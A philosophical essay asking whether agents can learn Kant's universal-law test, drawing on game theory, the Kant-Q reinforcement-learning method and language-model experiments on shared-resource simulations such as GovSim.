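A learner who has managed all this may know a hundred rules and take each of them to bind everyone, but still have no rule about the office coffee tin. According to Nichols, people learn to assume that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. That is reasonable if adults teach mainly by listing prohibitions, since a helpful teacher would have mentioned any others. But it leads her to think she may take coffee without paying. It would also have led every participant in the lake experiments to accept John's hook, so learned rules and this assumption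 can't explain why some participants objected only when widespread use of the hook would kill the fish.

She might do better by generalising over the rules themselves. Suppose she notices that the rules about fares, promises, queues and borrowed books all forbid acts that would stop working if everyone did them. If half of all the acts she might consider would fail in this way, and the rules were chosen without regard to this, the chance that eight rules in a row would all forbid such acts is $(1/2)^8$, or 1 in 256. Eight rules would then be fairly strong evidence that forbidden acts have this in common, so she wouldn't need to see many rules.

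The learner must also be able to imagine everyone doing an act and work out whether it would still achieve its purpose, because she can't notice a pattern in a feature she never computes. She must describe each act at the right level of detail, or the empty six o'clock tram will look like another example. She must prefer one general principle to a long list of separate rules, but tolerate some rules that don't fit, such as those about pyjamas and pork. None of this is specific to morality. People use the first ability when they plan and the preference for general principles when they do science, so a learner could have all of these without having the universal-law test built in. We don't know whether children combine them this way, because the experiments on overhypotheses used much simpler patterns.

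Children may also have an easier way to learn the test. A father who stops his daughter from picking a flower in the park may ask, "What if everybody did that?" After hearing this about flowers, litter and queues, she could begin to ask it herself about coffee. She would then have learned the procedure and be applying it to cases her father never mentioned. But he gave her both the question and its moral point, so it would be misleading to say she discovered the test by acting among others.

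Overhypotheses as Ayars and Nichols describe them also do a more limited job than Kant's test. They help a learner interpret a new rule once she knows there is one. Kant's test has to tell her that an act is wrong when nobody has made a rule about it, and sometimes when everybody permits it. May makes a related complaint about Nichols's theory as a whole, that the evidence it has people learn from is mainly what parents or society count as a violation. He doubts that this can explain why so many Americans changed their minds about gay people within a few decades. Often, he thinks, they found that they loved and respected a gay son or colleague while condemning other gay people, and resolved the inconsistency by dropping the condemnation. They were treating like cases alike, as Hare required, and relying on their own relationships more than on anyone's statement of the rules.

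When one of her society's rules conflicts with the principle she has generalised from them, a learner must either revise the principle or reject the rule. Suppose she grows up in a town that lets employers cheat migrant workers with false promises. She works out that these promises would get the employers no labour if everyone made such promises. If she is only fitting a principle to the town's rules, this practice is a counterexample, and she should revise the principle to exempt promises to migrants. Kant would say that she should condemn the practice. To do that, she must use the principle to judge the rules rather than to summarise them, and no number of further examples from the town would give her a reason to make that change.

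## Learning from payoffs in a shared environment

A learner who only fits principles to her town's rules can't find out that those rules are wrong. An agent that learns from payoffs depends less on other people's verdicts, because it tries things and does more of what worked. If such an agent began to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does, there would be good reason to think it had learned to do so by acting among others.

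### Two parcels

Researchers often study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down, but both lose if both do it. Suppose Albert and Brenda agree to trade by post. Each must send a parcel before the other's arrives, and can either pack the promised goods or send an empty box. Game theorists call the first cooperating and the second defecting. The payoffs are:

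| | Brenda cooperates | Brenda defects |
|---|---|---|
| Albert cooperates | 3 each | Albert 0, Brenda 5 |
| Albert defects | Albert 5, Brenda 0 | 1 each |

Albert's maxim of sending an empty box to get goods for nothing fails the universal-law test on the practical reading, because if everyone did it, nobody would get any goods.

Suppose that Albert makes thousands of trades, each with a stranger he will never deal with again, and learns only from his payoffs. In Q-learning, a standard method, he keeps a table of estimates of what each action is worth and adjusts it after every trade. He treats the strangers as part of his environment. If a fraction $q$ of them cooperate, he earns $3q$ on average by cooperating and $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$ by defecting. Defecting earns him $1 + q$ more, whatever $q$ is, so he learns to defect. If the strangers learn in the same way, everyone ends up earning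 1 per trade instead of the 3 they would earn if they all cooperated.

Everyone in this story has judged the payoffs correctly. Albert's table accurately lists what he gains by defecting while other people carry on as they are. It has no entry for what he would get if everyone changed together, so more trades won't lead him to make that comparison.

### When there will be another parcel

Albert may do better if he keeps trading with Brenda. Suppose each of them cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. After every trade there is a probability $\delta$ that they will trade again. Albert can expect $3/(1-\delta)$ in total if he always cooperates. If he defects now, he gets 5 once and 1 in each later trade, or $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

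$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So if there is at least a 50% chance of another trade, Albert has a selfish reason to send the goods. The economist John Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, describes this as his field's standard explanation of cooperation. He points out that it needs a game with no known end. If Albert and Brenda knew which trade was the last, neither could punish a defection in it, so both would defect. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the trade before, and so on back to the first.

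Albert, like Kant's shopkeeper, behaves well out of self-interest. He cooperates because of what Brenda might do to him next week, and he would cheat someone who was leaving town. The threat of retaliation can also support bad arrangements, such as a protection racket in which shopkeepers pay every month because they know they will be punished if they don't.

Learners may not even find the cooperative arrangement. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) had two Q-learners play the game repeatedly with these payoffs. The learners could remember the previous round and gave each later round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, equivalent to $\delta = 0.9$. Both still learned to defect every time. They chose at random half the time while learning, so perhaps neither could tell a punishment from a random defection. Permanent defection is also stable once it starts, since neither player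 gains by being the only one to cooperate.

### Paying an agent for other agents' success

Designers often avoid the problem by changing the agents' rewards. If Albert's reward is his own payoff plus $\alpha$ times Brenda's, then against a cooperator he gets $3 + 3\alpha$ for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so he cooperates if $\alpha$ is more than two thirds.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that such agents usually have to see one another's rewards, which people can't do. They had each agent learn to predict its own rewards, then use those predictions to estimate others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. They tested this in three games where independent learners fail to cooperate. In one, apples keep growing only if agents clean a river, which earns them no direct reward. The best agents trained this way did better than independent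 learners in all three games, and in two of them did as well as agents that could see everyone's rewards. But the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, because someone had to clean the river while the others ate the apples.

Each agent estimates what it would have received in another agent's place. It learns how well the others are doing, but the designers built in its concern for them. The agents never model what would happen if everyone did the same thing. That test would be a poor guide to cleaning a river, because if everyone cleaned, nobody would pick apples.

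### "What would I like all of us to do?"

Roemer keeps people's preferences the same but changes how they choose. Albert asks which action he would like both traders to take, and then takes it. He still considers only his own payoff, which is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so he cooperates, even in a single trade.

In a symmetric game, where every player has the same choices and the same payoffs, the action each player would most want everyone to take is a Kantian equilibrium. If $V(E, E, \ldots, E)$ is what a player gets when everyone does $E$, it is the action

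$$E^* = \arg\max_E V(E, E, \ldots, E).$$

Roemer says that ordinary players treat other people as part of the environment, while Kantian players treat them as part of the action. He proves that if each player's payoff always rises, or always falls, as the others do more, then no one can do better than in the Kantian outcome without someone else doing worse. This applies to people who fish in a shared lake, where each person catches less when the others fish more.

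Kantian equilibrium resembles Kant's test less than its name suggests. Kant's test rules out some maxims and permits the rest, whereas Roemer's rule picks the single best one. The best one can include some cheating. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5. If both players could choose at random, each would do best if both defected one time in six. Each would then average about 3.08, slightly more than the 3 they get by always cooperating. Kant would be unlikely to accept this, because he allowed no exceptions to strict duties for the sake of convenience.

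Roemer doesn't think payoffs alone would lead anyone to reason this way. In a game that people play only once, he says, the rational choice is to defect. His question becomes natural when past experience or culture gives people grounds to trust one another. Some people, whom he calls conditional Kantians, recycle only if they see that enough of their neighbours do. They learn from experience when to ask the question, but he doesn't explain how they learned to ask it.

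### Part selfish, part Kantian

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let people be Kantian to some degree. If Albert does $x$ and Brenda does $y$, let $w(x, y)$ be his payoff. He then chooses as if he were maximising

$$u_\kappa(x, y) = (1 - \kappa)\, w(x, y) + \kappa\, w(x, x).$$

The first part is what he actually gets, and the second is what he would get if Brenda acted as he does. His degree of morality, $\kappa$, sets how much the second part counts. At $\kappa = 0$ he is selfish, and at $\kappa = 1$ he follows Roemer's rule.

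To see when he cooperates, compare what each action costs him in the real trade and in the imagined one. In the imagined trade, cooperating gives him 3 and defecting 1, so cooperating is always ahead by 2. In the real trade, it depends on Brenda:

- If she cooperates, he gives up 2 by cooperating (3 instead of 5). He cooperates if $2\kappa > 2(1 - \kappa)$, so $\kappa$ must be more than one half.
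- If she defects, he gives up only 1 (0 instead of 1). He cooperates if $2\kappa > 1 - \kappa$, so $\kappa$ must be more than one third.

With a $\kappa$ of 0.4, Albert would therefore send Brenda goods if he expected her to cheat him and an empty box if he expected her to be honest. This is a strange sort of morality, since her conduct matters to him only because it changes how much he loses by cooperating, and he isn't trying to reward or punish her.

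*Homo moralis* also differs from an altruist, who cares about Brenda's welfare. In *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023), Alger points out that information about the other person's welfare would not affect *homo moralis* at all.

In the many-player model in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), a person imagines each of the others switching to her behaviour with probability $\kappa$. A tram passenger with a $\kappa$ of 0.1 would picture about 100 out of 1,000 others dodging the fare with her. If nobody else actually dodges and the company can survive 200 dodgers, she sees no harm in dodging. Someone who universalises only partly can therefore imagine too few people to cross the threshold, and so miss the kind of harm that universalising is useful for detecting.

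### When selection favours it

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would survive if people inherited them, met in pairs and couldn't see what the other person wanted. They didn't set out to model Kant. They found that which preferences survive depends on assortativity, the tendency of like to meet like. Let $r$ be the probability that someone with a rare new trait meets another person who has it. In a population that mixes at random, $r$ is 0, but it is higher where relatives live close together.

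Suppose nearly everyone in the parcel game cooperates and earns 3, and a few newcomers always defect. A newcomer gets 5 when he meets a cooperator and 1 when he meets another newcomer, so he averages $5(1 - r) + r = 5 - 4r$. He does worse than the cooperators if $r$ is more than one half. Now suppose nearly everyone defects and earns 1, and a few newcomers cooperate. The newcomers average $3r$, so they do better than the defectors if $r$ is more than one third.

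A *homo moralis* whose $\kappa$ equals $r$ values each action by what it would earn a rare newcomer who took it, and picks the best. Alger explains that a population of such people is hard to invade because they already play the strategy that would earn a newcomer most. If people meet at random, $r$ is 0, and selection favours plain selfishness. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) infers that if markets bring like people together less often than business partnerships do, we should expect less morality in market dealings than between business partners.

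The result is less secure than it sounds. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the original theorem and a way to repair it, but finds that the result fails if players may randomise or settle on playing different roles. It also fails if people can see one another's preferences. Alger describes two people fishing in a common lake, one of whom is known to be spiteful. The other expects overfishing and cuts back. This leaves more fish for the spiteful one, so spite can spread.

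Even where *homo moralis* wins, selection acts on what people do. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) notes that evolution can favour cooperation without anyone consciously following the Golden Rule. A creature with a fixed habit of sending the goods would do just as well in the parcel game as one that imagined everybody sending empty boxes. Alger thinks preferences are more useful than fixed habits because they also guide people in new situations, so evolution might produce something like the procedure. But the procedure would then be built in rather than learned.

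### Magical thinking

Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, objects that Kantian players seem to act as if they could influence things outside their control. Istrate (2021) reports in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* that Elster calls this a form of magical thinking. Albert can't put goods in Brenda's parcel by filling his own. If he cooperates because he would like both of them to cooperate, he seems to be acting as if wanting this could make it happen.

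The mathematics partly supports the charge. Suppose Albert is superstitious and believes that, with probability $\kappa$, whatever he does will make Brenda do the same. His expected payoff is then $(1 - \kappa)\,w(x, y) + \kappa\,w(x, x)$, exactly the *homo moralis* formula, so we can't tell from his trades whether he is moral or superstitious. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes the similarity, and Daley and Sadowski (2017) modeled players who behave as if choosing an action made their opponents more likely to choose it.

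Albert doesn't have to believe anything false, though. Like Kant's borrower, he may be imagining everyone doing the same only as a test. Roemer also argues that Kantian players have ordinary preferences and aren't irrational. This answers Elster, but it means that Albert can't justify his method by his payoffs. If he cooperates on principle, he scores 2 points less than he would by defecting whenever Brenda cooperates, and 1 point less whenever she defects. A learner that maximizes only its own points will therefore abandon the principle.

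Some agents can do better than this. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, it will lead anyone who reasons as he does to cooperate too. He called such reasoning superrationality. Suppose Albert and Brenda are two copies of one program facing the same decision. They will make the same choice although neither affects the other, just as two calculators of the same make give the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each and 1 each. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that AI agents can share their source code, so the assumption that they are copies is not far-fetched.

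If Brenda really is Albert's copy, he can't get 5 by defecting, because that would require her to choose differently from him. Some decision theorists would still tell him to defect, because his choice doesn't cause hers and he would do better by defecting whatever she does.

Being alike isn't enough for cooperation, however. The two Q-learners that always defected were running the same program. Copies cooperate only if their reasoning takes their similarity into account. Superrationality also gives Albert no reason to be honest with anyone who thinks differently from him, and the boys who took the toddler's marbles could all be superrational and still keep them.

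### How Kant-Q learns

Bharadwaj and colleagues designed Kant-Q, a small change to Q-learning, to learn a Kantian equilibrium in a game whose payoffs the agents don't know. An ordinary Q-learner's table gives the value of each of Albert's actions, averaged over what other people do. In Kant-Q, each entry gives the value of everyone taking the same action, so the parcel game has one entry for both people cooperating, one for both defecting, and none for one cheating the other.

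Each round goes as follows:

1. Albert usually takes the action with the higher entry, but sometimes he picks one at random.
2. He gets his own payoff and a signal, called the match bit, that tells him only whether everyone did the same as he did.
3. If they didn't, he leaves his table as it was.
4. If they did, he updates the entry for that action.

The update is

$$Q(s, \bar{a}) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q(s, \bar{a}) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', \bar{a}') \right].$$

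Here $\bar{a}$ means that everyone does $a$, $r$ is Albert's payoff, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to future payoffs. The step size $\alpha$ determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, and it shrinks as the entry receives more updates.

With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the entry for cooperating settles at $3/(1 - 0.9) = 30$, the value of both players cooperating forever. The entry for defecting settles at $1 + 0.9 \times 30 = 28$, the value of both players defecting once and then returning to cooperation, so Albert cooperates. Occasionally he defects while Brenda cooperates. He then gets 5, the best payoff in the game, but learns nothing from it because the match bit is 0.

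The proof that Kant-Q works is short and relies on the known result that Q-learning works for a single agent. Independent learners usually have trouble because the others keep changing their behavior, which changes the value of each action. In Kant-Q, the others affect only the timing of Albert's updates. He updates his table only when everyone has just taken the same action, so it is as if one agent were choosing for all of them. If every entry keeps getting updates, all the agents' tables converge to the same values. If each situation also has a single best common action, every agent eventually prefers it.

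In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate every time in all five runs of 300,000 rounds each. Ordinary Q-learners defected, and so did Friend-Q agents. Friend-Q assumes that the other player will help, so each agent chose to defect, which would earn it 5 if the other cooperated. Kant-Q differs from Friend-Q only in leaving such unequal outcomes out of the table. A team version of Q-learning, which rewarded each agent with the average payoff, also learned to cooperate.

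### Two hundred agents, one set of dice

Kant-Q learns only when everyone does the same thing, which soon becomes rare as the group grows. Suppose each of $N$ agents acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and then picks one of $m$ actions. The probability that they all try a particular action that none of them currently favours is

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\right)^N.$$

In the two-player game, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $m = 2$, the chance that both players try a given action together at random is 1 in 16. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Kant-Q on a simulated lake, first built to test language models, where each agent chooses among eight sizes of catch. Each agent tries a given size at random 1 time in 16. With 5 agents, they all try it together about once in a million visits to the same situation, and the training lasted only a million steps. With 10 agents, it happens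 about once in a trillion visits, and with 200, about once in $10^{241}$. The proof still holds, but the training it requires would take too long to run.

They solved this with shared exploration. Before training, the agents agree on a starting number for their random number generators, and from then on they all roll the same dice. Everyone makes the same random choice at every step, so every step produces an update. After training, each agent follows its own table. The amount of training needed then hardly depends on the size of the group. The trained agents fished a full lake for up to twelve months:

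| Method | 5 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared dice | 12 months, 120 tons each | 12 months, 120 tons each |
| Kant-Q, separate dice | 5.4 months, 50 tons each | 1 month, 20 tons each |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 month, 20 tons each | 1 month, 20 tons each |
| Team Q-learning, less random exploration | 12 months, 113 tons each on average | 1 month, 20 tons each |

The successful agents learned to take 10 tons each from a full lake. Together they took half the fish, which was just what the lake could replace. They also caught equal amounts, while the five team learners learned roughly how much to take in total but divided it unequally.

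This result is weaker evidence for universalising than it looks, because the comparison isn't quite fair. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave shared dice only to Kant-Q. If ordinary Q-learners rolled the same dice, every step would be a match for them too, and they would make the same updates as Kant-Q. They should therefore also learn to take 10 tons. With separate dice, Kant-Q failed on the lake even with five agents. The success on the lake therefore comes from the shared dice, and only the two-player game shows that the Kantian update itself makes a difference.

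### What the agents found out for themselves

Kant-Q agents do learn from experience that taking 10 tons of fish is better than taking 5 or 15. If the fish bred more slowly, the agents would learn to take less.

But the agents didn't learn to compare everyone doing one thing with everyone doing another, because Bharadwaj and colleagues built that comparison in by leaving unequal outcomes out of the table. Without the 5 it gets by cheating in its table, an agent can't weigh that 5 against the 3 and decide that it ought to be honest. It also doesn't have to work out what counts as doing the same thing. It gets a fixed list of actions and a signal that shows whether they match, so Anscombe's question of which description is relevant is settled before the agent starts.

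When the agents share the same random draws, they hardly learn from one another. During training, every other agent always acts as the learner does, so the learner is never cheated while cooperating and never gains by cheating agents that cooperate. Kant asks us to imagine everyone acting as we do, but we live in a world where others can act differently.

Other methods leave more to be learned from experience. In their review of earlier work, Bharadwaj and colleagues describe learners that estimate how strongly other agents' choices correlate with their own, based on how those agents behave or how similar they appear. Suppose Albert keeps count and finds that Brenda cooperates with probability $a$ when he cooperates and $b$ when he defects. He should then expect $3a$ from cooperating and $1 + 4b$ from defecting. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, he should expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from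 defecting. If Brenda's choices are independent of his, $a$ and $b$ are equal and defecting always has the higher expected payoff.

Albert could learn this way that he and Brenda succeed or fail together, without anyone building in the idea. This wouldn't be magical thinking, because he has evidence. It is probably the closest that learning from payoffs comes to producing universal reasoning. But Albert has learned a fact about Brenda, and he will stop cooperating with her if it stops being true. He also has no reason to extend the idea to people whose choices don't follow his. To apply the universal-law test, he would have to consider everyone acting on his maxim precisely when he knows that they won't.

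### Meeting a cheat

Kant-Q agents are easy to exploit. Suppose Albert has trained with Brenda, so that the values in his table are 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting, and he then starts trading with a man who always sends an empty box. Each time Albert cooperates, he gets 0, but their actions don't match, so the value of cooperating stays at 30. If he happens to defect, their actions match, and the update gives $1 + 0.9 \times 30 = 28$ again. Cooperating therefore keeps the higher value, and Albert will go on sending goods to this man indefinitely.

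An untrained Albert might escape the cheat, but only by luck. Bharadwaj and colleagues started their agents' tables with random numbers between 0 and 1. If Albert met the cheat with such a table, his entry for defecting would rise towards 10 while his entry for cooperating stayed below 1, so he would learn to defect without detecting the cheating.

Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest having an agent test whether the others are Kantian and switch to self-interest if they aren't. That would make Albert a conditional Kantian like Roemer's recyclers. It would also take him further from Kant, who says in the *Groundwork* that the law still fully binds a rational being who can't count on everyone else to follow it. Other people's cheating may change which maxim Albert should test, since refusing to send goods to a known cheat is a different maxim from sending an empty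 box to an honest partner. Kant-Q can't make that distinction because it checks only whether two actions match.

### Players who are not alike

Kant's own example involves a borrower and a lender, who have different choices and want different things. "Everyone does the same as I do" has no clear meaning in such a game, and Kant-Q doesn't apply to it. Roemer offers two substitutes for cases where people differ but make the same kind of contribution. A fisherman considering fishing 5% longer can ask whether he would like everyone to fish 5% longer, and a hunter who wants a two-hour nap can ask whether he would like everyone to take one. Neither substitute defines what it would mean for a lender to do the same as a borrower. Roemer admits that these ways of thinking don't come naturally, and offers them as advice rather than a description of how people reason.

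Even players who are exactly alike sometimes need to do different things. Istrate discusses a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which twenty people may each send in their name, and a person wins a prize only if no one else sends theirs. Nobody wins if everyone sends in their name or if no one does. The best common plan is for each person to send in their name with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. Istrate also proves that finding the best random plan of this kind can be too hard for a computer in practice, even with two players.

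Two actions can also be equally good for everyone, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. Two Kantian drivers who each pick a side without consulting the other may collide.

Mohamed and colleagues used a game of this kind, in which some agents must pull a lever so that others can leave a room. If everyone stood at the lever, nobody would go through the door. Taking turns would work as a law for everyone, and it has the form of a maxim because it says what to do in which circumstances. Copying your partner's last move also has that form, and it can require two people to act differently on the same day. Bharadwaj and colleagues consider universalising policies, rather than actions, the main unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a Kant-Q agent can't learn that everyone should take turns, though it can learn a fixed action such as everyone taking 10 tons of fish.

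## Universalisation in language models

Unlike a Kant-Q agent, which never encounters an argument about sharing fish, a language model is trained on many such arguments. Its makers train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The writing includes the *Groundwork*, two centuries of objections to it, and many parents asking what would happen if everybody did that. Unlike Delphi's training examples, ordinary writing contains people's reasons as well as their verdicts, so a model could learn the universal-law test itself as well as particular rules.

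A language model would then have learned the universalisation test from people, as the girl did when her father stopped her picking flowers. It is still unclear whether the model can use the test on its own, and whether it will do so when it has something to lose.

### Five fishermen and a lake

In the best-known experiment on this, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put five agents beside a lake, with one language model playing all five. They called the simulation GovSim. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the fish that are left then double, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can fish again. The game lasts twelve months. After each catch, a mayor reads out what everyone took and the agents discuss it. Their instructions tell them to earn as much as they can in the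 long run. (Bharadwaj and colleagues later trained Kant-Q on the same lake.)

If the lake holds $h$ tons and the agents take $x$ between them, the stock does not shrink as long as

$$2(h - x) \ge h, \quad \text{that is, } x \le \frac{h}{2}.$$

Five fishers can take 50 tons of fish a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a pasture and factory owners on a river.

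Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the whole year in 53% of its runs. Most of the others used it up in the first month or two.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, an idea they took from the experiments on John's fishing hook. In the fishing version, the sentence was "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with a number in place of F. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent gathered 29 more units.

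Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs for each model. The lake lasted this many months on average:

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
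| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

The strongest models managed with or without it. The weaker ones all failed without it, and a few failed anyway.

### What the sentence gives away

Piatti and colleagues describe the sentence as a prompt to universalise, but it leaves the agent very little universalising to do, because it already supplies the description of the act, the supposition that everyone does it, and the result. It also includes a number, F, which they define as the limit for the whole group, 50 tons from a full lake. With that value the sentence would be true but nearly useless, since five agents taking 11 tons each already shrink the stock. The version for factory owners instead uses 10, the limit for each agent.

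The catches suggest that the agents saw 10 as well. With the sentence, GPT-4o-mini's agents averaged exactly 10 tons a month each. GPT-4o's agents had kept the lake alive without it by catching only about 6 tons each, but with it they caught nearly 10. Knowing the safe limit would lead cautious agents to catch more, which a reminder to think about everyone would be unlikely to do.

Both teams compared runs with the whole sentence to runs without it, so their results don't show which part of the sentence changed the agents' behaviour. To separate the two explanations, one could tell some agents that 10 tons is a safe catch without mentioning anybody else, and ask others what would happen if everyone did the same without giving a number.

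The mistakes that agents make without help are more informative. GPT-4o-mini's agents each took exactly 20 tons in the first month, a fifth of all the fish in the lake. Each seems to have accounted for the other four agents but not for the fish needing to breed. An agent like this already considers everyone taking the same share, but lacks a fact or a calculation.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mistake in the pasture version. Many of the agents asked for half the grass each, which would have let the pasture recover if there had been only one shepherd. Their requests did not fall as the number of shepherds rose from 5 to 100. These agents took account of the grass growing back but not of one another. Of the two mistakes, only this one is a failure to universalise.

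Yuan and colleagues left out the extra sentence because it would have given the agents the reasoning they were meant to produce. They also left out the monthly discussions, so their results don't isolate the effect of omitting the sentence. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, with its extended reasoning switched off, so the failures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The agents kept the lake going for 47% of the twelve months on average when they could reason as they liked. The researchers then gave them written instructions to work out from the scene how to divide whatever they would otherwise fight over, assuming that the others were reasoning the same way. With these instructions, which included no tonnage, the lake lasted 99% of the time.

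So an agent can do without the number if it has a suitable procedure. But the researchers supplied this procedure by writing Hofstadter's superrationality into a prompt. In longer runs, these agents sometimes lost the pasture or the river in a single round when they divided all of it among themselves instead of half, as GPT-4o-mini's agents had done with the fish.

GPT-4-turbo is better evidence that a model can learn universal-law reasoning from its training. Its agents took 10 tons each in the first month, before any of them had spoken and without being given a hint.

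### Reciting, applying and obeying

A model could succeed at GovSim by repeating an argument it has read, and some models do repeat one. In a mixed group that Curvo and colleagues set up, a GPT-4o-mini agent had just taken 20 tons when a DeepSeek agent pointed out that the lake would run down if they all increased their catches. The DeepSeek agent proposed 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed, repeating the same reason. With four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake lasted the year in every run.

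The pasture version comes from Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which was almost certainly in these models' training data in some form. But the models in Piatti and colleagues' study did worse with the pasture than with the lake, so they can't have been relying only on the famous example.

A model that had the procedure should be able to apply it to cases it hasn't read about. The tests partly measure this by changing the numbers or the story. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 problems with varying figures, and when the models had to choose a catch alone, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Newer models do far better on this sort of problem. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the weakest of six models got 82% right on a similar test for a related game.

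Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and somebody has to clear it at their own expense, but kept the mathematics the same. Of eleven models that played both versions, three always kept the lake going for the full year and eight always kept the house liveable, with no extra sentence in either. The agents in the house sometimes discussed a rota, which the fishermen never did. Curvo and colleagues suspect that the models have picked up either people's tendency to take greater risks to avoid losses or human habits of sharing chores. If the second explanation is right, much of what the models learned from text is customs about particular situations. Someone who works out what would happen if everyone did the same should not need to know those customs.

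All of these cases involve using up or looking after something shared. None requires a model to find the maxim behind a false promise or to judge a kind of act that people have never argued about.

Acceptance is harder to test this way. GovSim's agents aim to earn money over many months, and they earn nothing once the lake is empty, so they have a self-interested reason to spare the fish, just as Kant's shopkeeper had a self-interested reason to be honest.

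Borah's game is a better test. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave in it doubles each round, up to $120. In each of twelve rounds, an agent receives a third of what it takes out and a quarter of whatever all four leave in. If nobody takes anything from a full pool, each gets $30. If each takes $15, the pool still refills, but each gets only $5 + $15 = $20. Yet an agent that takes $15 while the others take nothing gains $5 and loses $3.75, which leaves it $1.25 better off. The maxim of taking money out in order to end up with more is therefore self-defeating when everybody follows it. An agent that asked what it would like all four to do would take nothing.

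The models were given the payoff rule, under which groups that took nothing would have earned $1,440 in total over the twelve rounds. GPT-5's groups earned about $925 and GPT-4o's about $1,052, and the pool survived in every run for both. GPT-4o's agents did better because they took less. The four agents played by Llama-3.3-70B earned $920 every time, exactly what they would get by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the last. If that is what they did, they preserved the pool for as long as it benefited them. The agents were pursuing the payoffs they had been given, so these results don't show that they couldn't have worked out the universal answer, but do suggest that they weren't acting on it.

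### Alignment without moral agency

In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that machines could follow Kantian principles without being moral agents. She concedes that today's systems lack practical judgement, which some Kantians rely on to fit principles to circumstances. But language models are built on the transformer, a design that makes their response to each word depend on the words around it. Sanwoolu argues that this sensitivity to context can take the place of practical judgement and let a model form maxims that include the morally important facts. She compares the model to a child who learns honesty by imitating honest adults before becoming a full moral agent.

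This is a promising answer to the problem Singh's program left unsolved. Nobody had to tell a language model explicitly that deceit matters and the colour of the lender's hat doesn't, because people's writing reflects Herman's rules of moral salience. But a transformer is just as sensitive to context that shouldn't matter, as the cases of the lake and the rubbish show. The child in Sanwoolu's comparison also eventually asks why she should be honest, and Sanwoolu's account of how machines learn leaves out this step.

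Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, deny that a Kantian machine is feasible. They argue that a machine carries out commands that its programmers chose in order to please users, so it acts at most in conformity with duty and never from duty. They also argue that "ought" makes sense only for someone who could do otherwise, and that a machine has no choice. Powers, by contrast, had considered a machine's freedom from weakness of will an advantage.

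The argument from choice proves less than Manna and Nath want. Kant describes a holy will, which cannot act wrongly and to which "ought" doesn't apply, and he calls it perfectly good. Showing that a machine's behaviour has ordinary causes isn't enough either, because Manna and Nath themselves read Kant as holding that human freedom exists alongside such causes. Their point about where the machine's principle comes from is stronger. It fits a hand-coded robot better than a language model, since no programmer told GPT-4o-mini to take 20 tons of fish, although its makers did choose what to reward. Manna and Nath would accept a machine that performs Kantian ethics on the basis of utility, which is fairly close to what Sanwoolu proposes.

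*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim, that no system built entirely by optimisation can respond to norms. Sarma thinks responding to norms requires treating some limits as non-negotiable and being able to stop when one is threatened. The usual training combines everything people want from a model into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only changes how many points each outcome is worth, which in Sarma's view is why a cleverly worded request can still get past the refusal. Having an AI grade the answers against written principles doesn't help either, because the grades go into the same score.

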